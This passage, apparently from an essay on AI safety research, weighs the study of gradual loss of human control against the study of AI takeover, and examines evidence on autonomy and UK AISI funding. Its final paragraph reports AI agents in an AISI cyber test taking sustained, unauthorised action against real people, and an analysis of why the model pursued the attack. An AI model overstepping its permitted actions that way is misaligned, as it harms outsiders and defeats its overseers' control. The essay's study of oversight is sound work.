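People have also argued, more crudely, over the word "safety". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that people were confusing the survival of civilisation with the diversity of the people in AI-generated pictures. He is right that these are different problems, but his objection doesn't apply to Kulveit and colleagues, who also write about whether humanity keeps control of its future.

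The two camps can agree on who should study what even if they disagree on which risk is worse. With the invented yields, a field team should study gradual risk unless a unit of evidence on takeover is worth more than four units on gradual risk. A laboratory should study takeover as long as a unit of evidence on takeover is worth more than one unit on gradual risk. Anyone who values a unit on takeover at between one and four units on gradual risk should therefore assign the teams the same way. The camps still disagree about how many teams of each kind to fund, and comparative advantage can't resolve that.

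### What policymakers have been told

*International AI Safety Report 2026* treats human autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Its section on autonomy covers declining skills, automation bias and emotional dependence on chatbots. One of its stronger sources is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

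A weaker study surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more rated their own critical thinking habits lower. Participants chose how much to use AI, so the survey can't show that heavier use came before weaker habits.

The report also cites the Polish colonoscopy study, but describes it as a drop of 6% in clinicians' "ability to detect tumours". The detection rate fell by six percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, which is about a fifth of the original rate:

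6.0 ÷ 28.4 ≈ 21%

"Ability" is also too strong a word, because lower attention or a change in patients could have caused the fall. The summary therefore suggests that the change is better understood than it is, in addition to understating its size. The report does call the wider research on AI and critical thinking "nascent" and asks for further studies.

The report is more useful on what evidence is missing. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, few long-term studies, and limited access to data on how people use chatbots. Some researchers argue that individuals' losses of autonomy could accumulate across the economy and politics until they cross a threshold. The report calls this highly speculative and finds that researchers lack methods to detect such aggregate effects. It therefore offers little support for the view that researchers can already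 measure gradual progress toward catastrophe, though it supports measuring the individual effects that could contribute to it.

It lists field-testing among 14 example methods for analysing risk and describes it as a complement to testing models. It also mentions "reliance drills", in which an employer checks whether staff rely too heavily on AI. Such a drill could supply the known answers that most of the cases lacked.

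### Funding and access

Companies, mainly Google and Anthropic, paid for much of the research on chatbots and coding agents in these cases. A public funder would have less of a stake in the results.

The clearest public example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body best known for testing advanced models. Its Societal Resilience team monitors how organisations and the public use AI. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities for the team: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The first, whose examples include power grids and telecommunications, is close to institutional dependence. The team chose harms that it thought it could feasibly track and reduce. That is a reasonable criterion for a new team, but it makes a permanent loss of human influence hard to include.

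In April 2025, AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting the systems that society relies on. Competition was fairly strong, since outside reviewers had shortlisted 82 applications, according to AISI's account of the selection. By February 2026, total funding for the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million, according to AISI's blog. The 20 grants can have cost no more than:

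20 × £200,000 = £4 million

The alignment total is nearly seven times as large. The comparison is rough because the Alignment Project also has outside backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI also supports work on societal risks through a separate Challenge Fund. But not all 20 grants went to field research, and one area they cover is the theory of how AI systems make decisions. The ratio may be right if takeover is the more urgent risk. Still, the gap suggests that long studies of people and institutions could be so few because of a shortage of money as well as the difficulty of the subject.

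Grants don't provide access to data, so AISI has sometimes used what is public. It examined what people wrote in a Reddit community of more than two million users interested in AI companions when the chatbots stopped working. Some described "symptoms of withdrawal", including anxiety, disrupted sleep and neglected responsibilities, according to TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support*. The outages were cheap natural experiments, and users couldn't plan around them as participants in the South Korean diary study could. However, people who weren't bothered by an outage had little reason to post about it. To learn how common withdrawal is, researchers would need the company's records of who was using the chatbot before it failed.

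Cooperation with companies may provide better data. In May 2026, AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announced joint research that will include studying how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. An agreement like this can give researchers access to records that outsiders would never see, but the company can usually decide which records, and for how long. Deployers gave permission in several of the cases, as OpenAI did for METR and the software company did for He and colleagues. The royal commission on Robodebt, by contrast, could compel people to testify and hand over documents, but it was set up only after the damage had been done.

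AISI has itself become a possible field site. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published its own analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and what could be learned about oversight. AISI could invite sociologists to question its engineers about a failed test, although it can't order a company to do the same.
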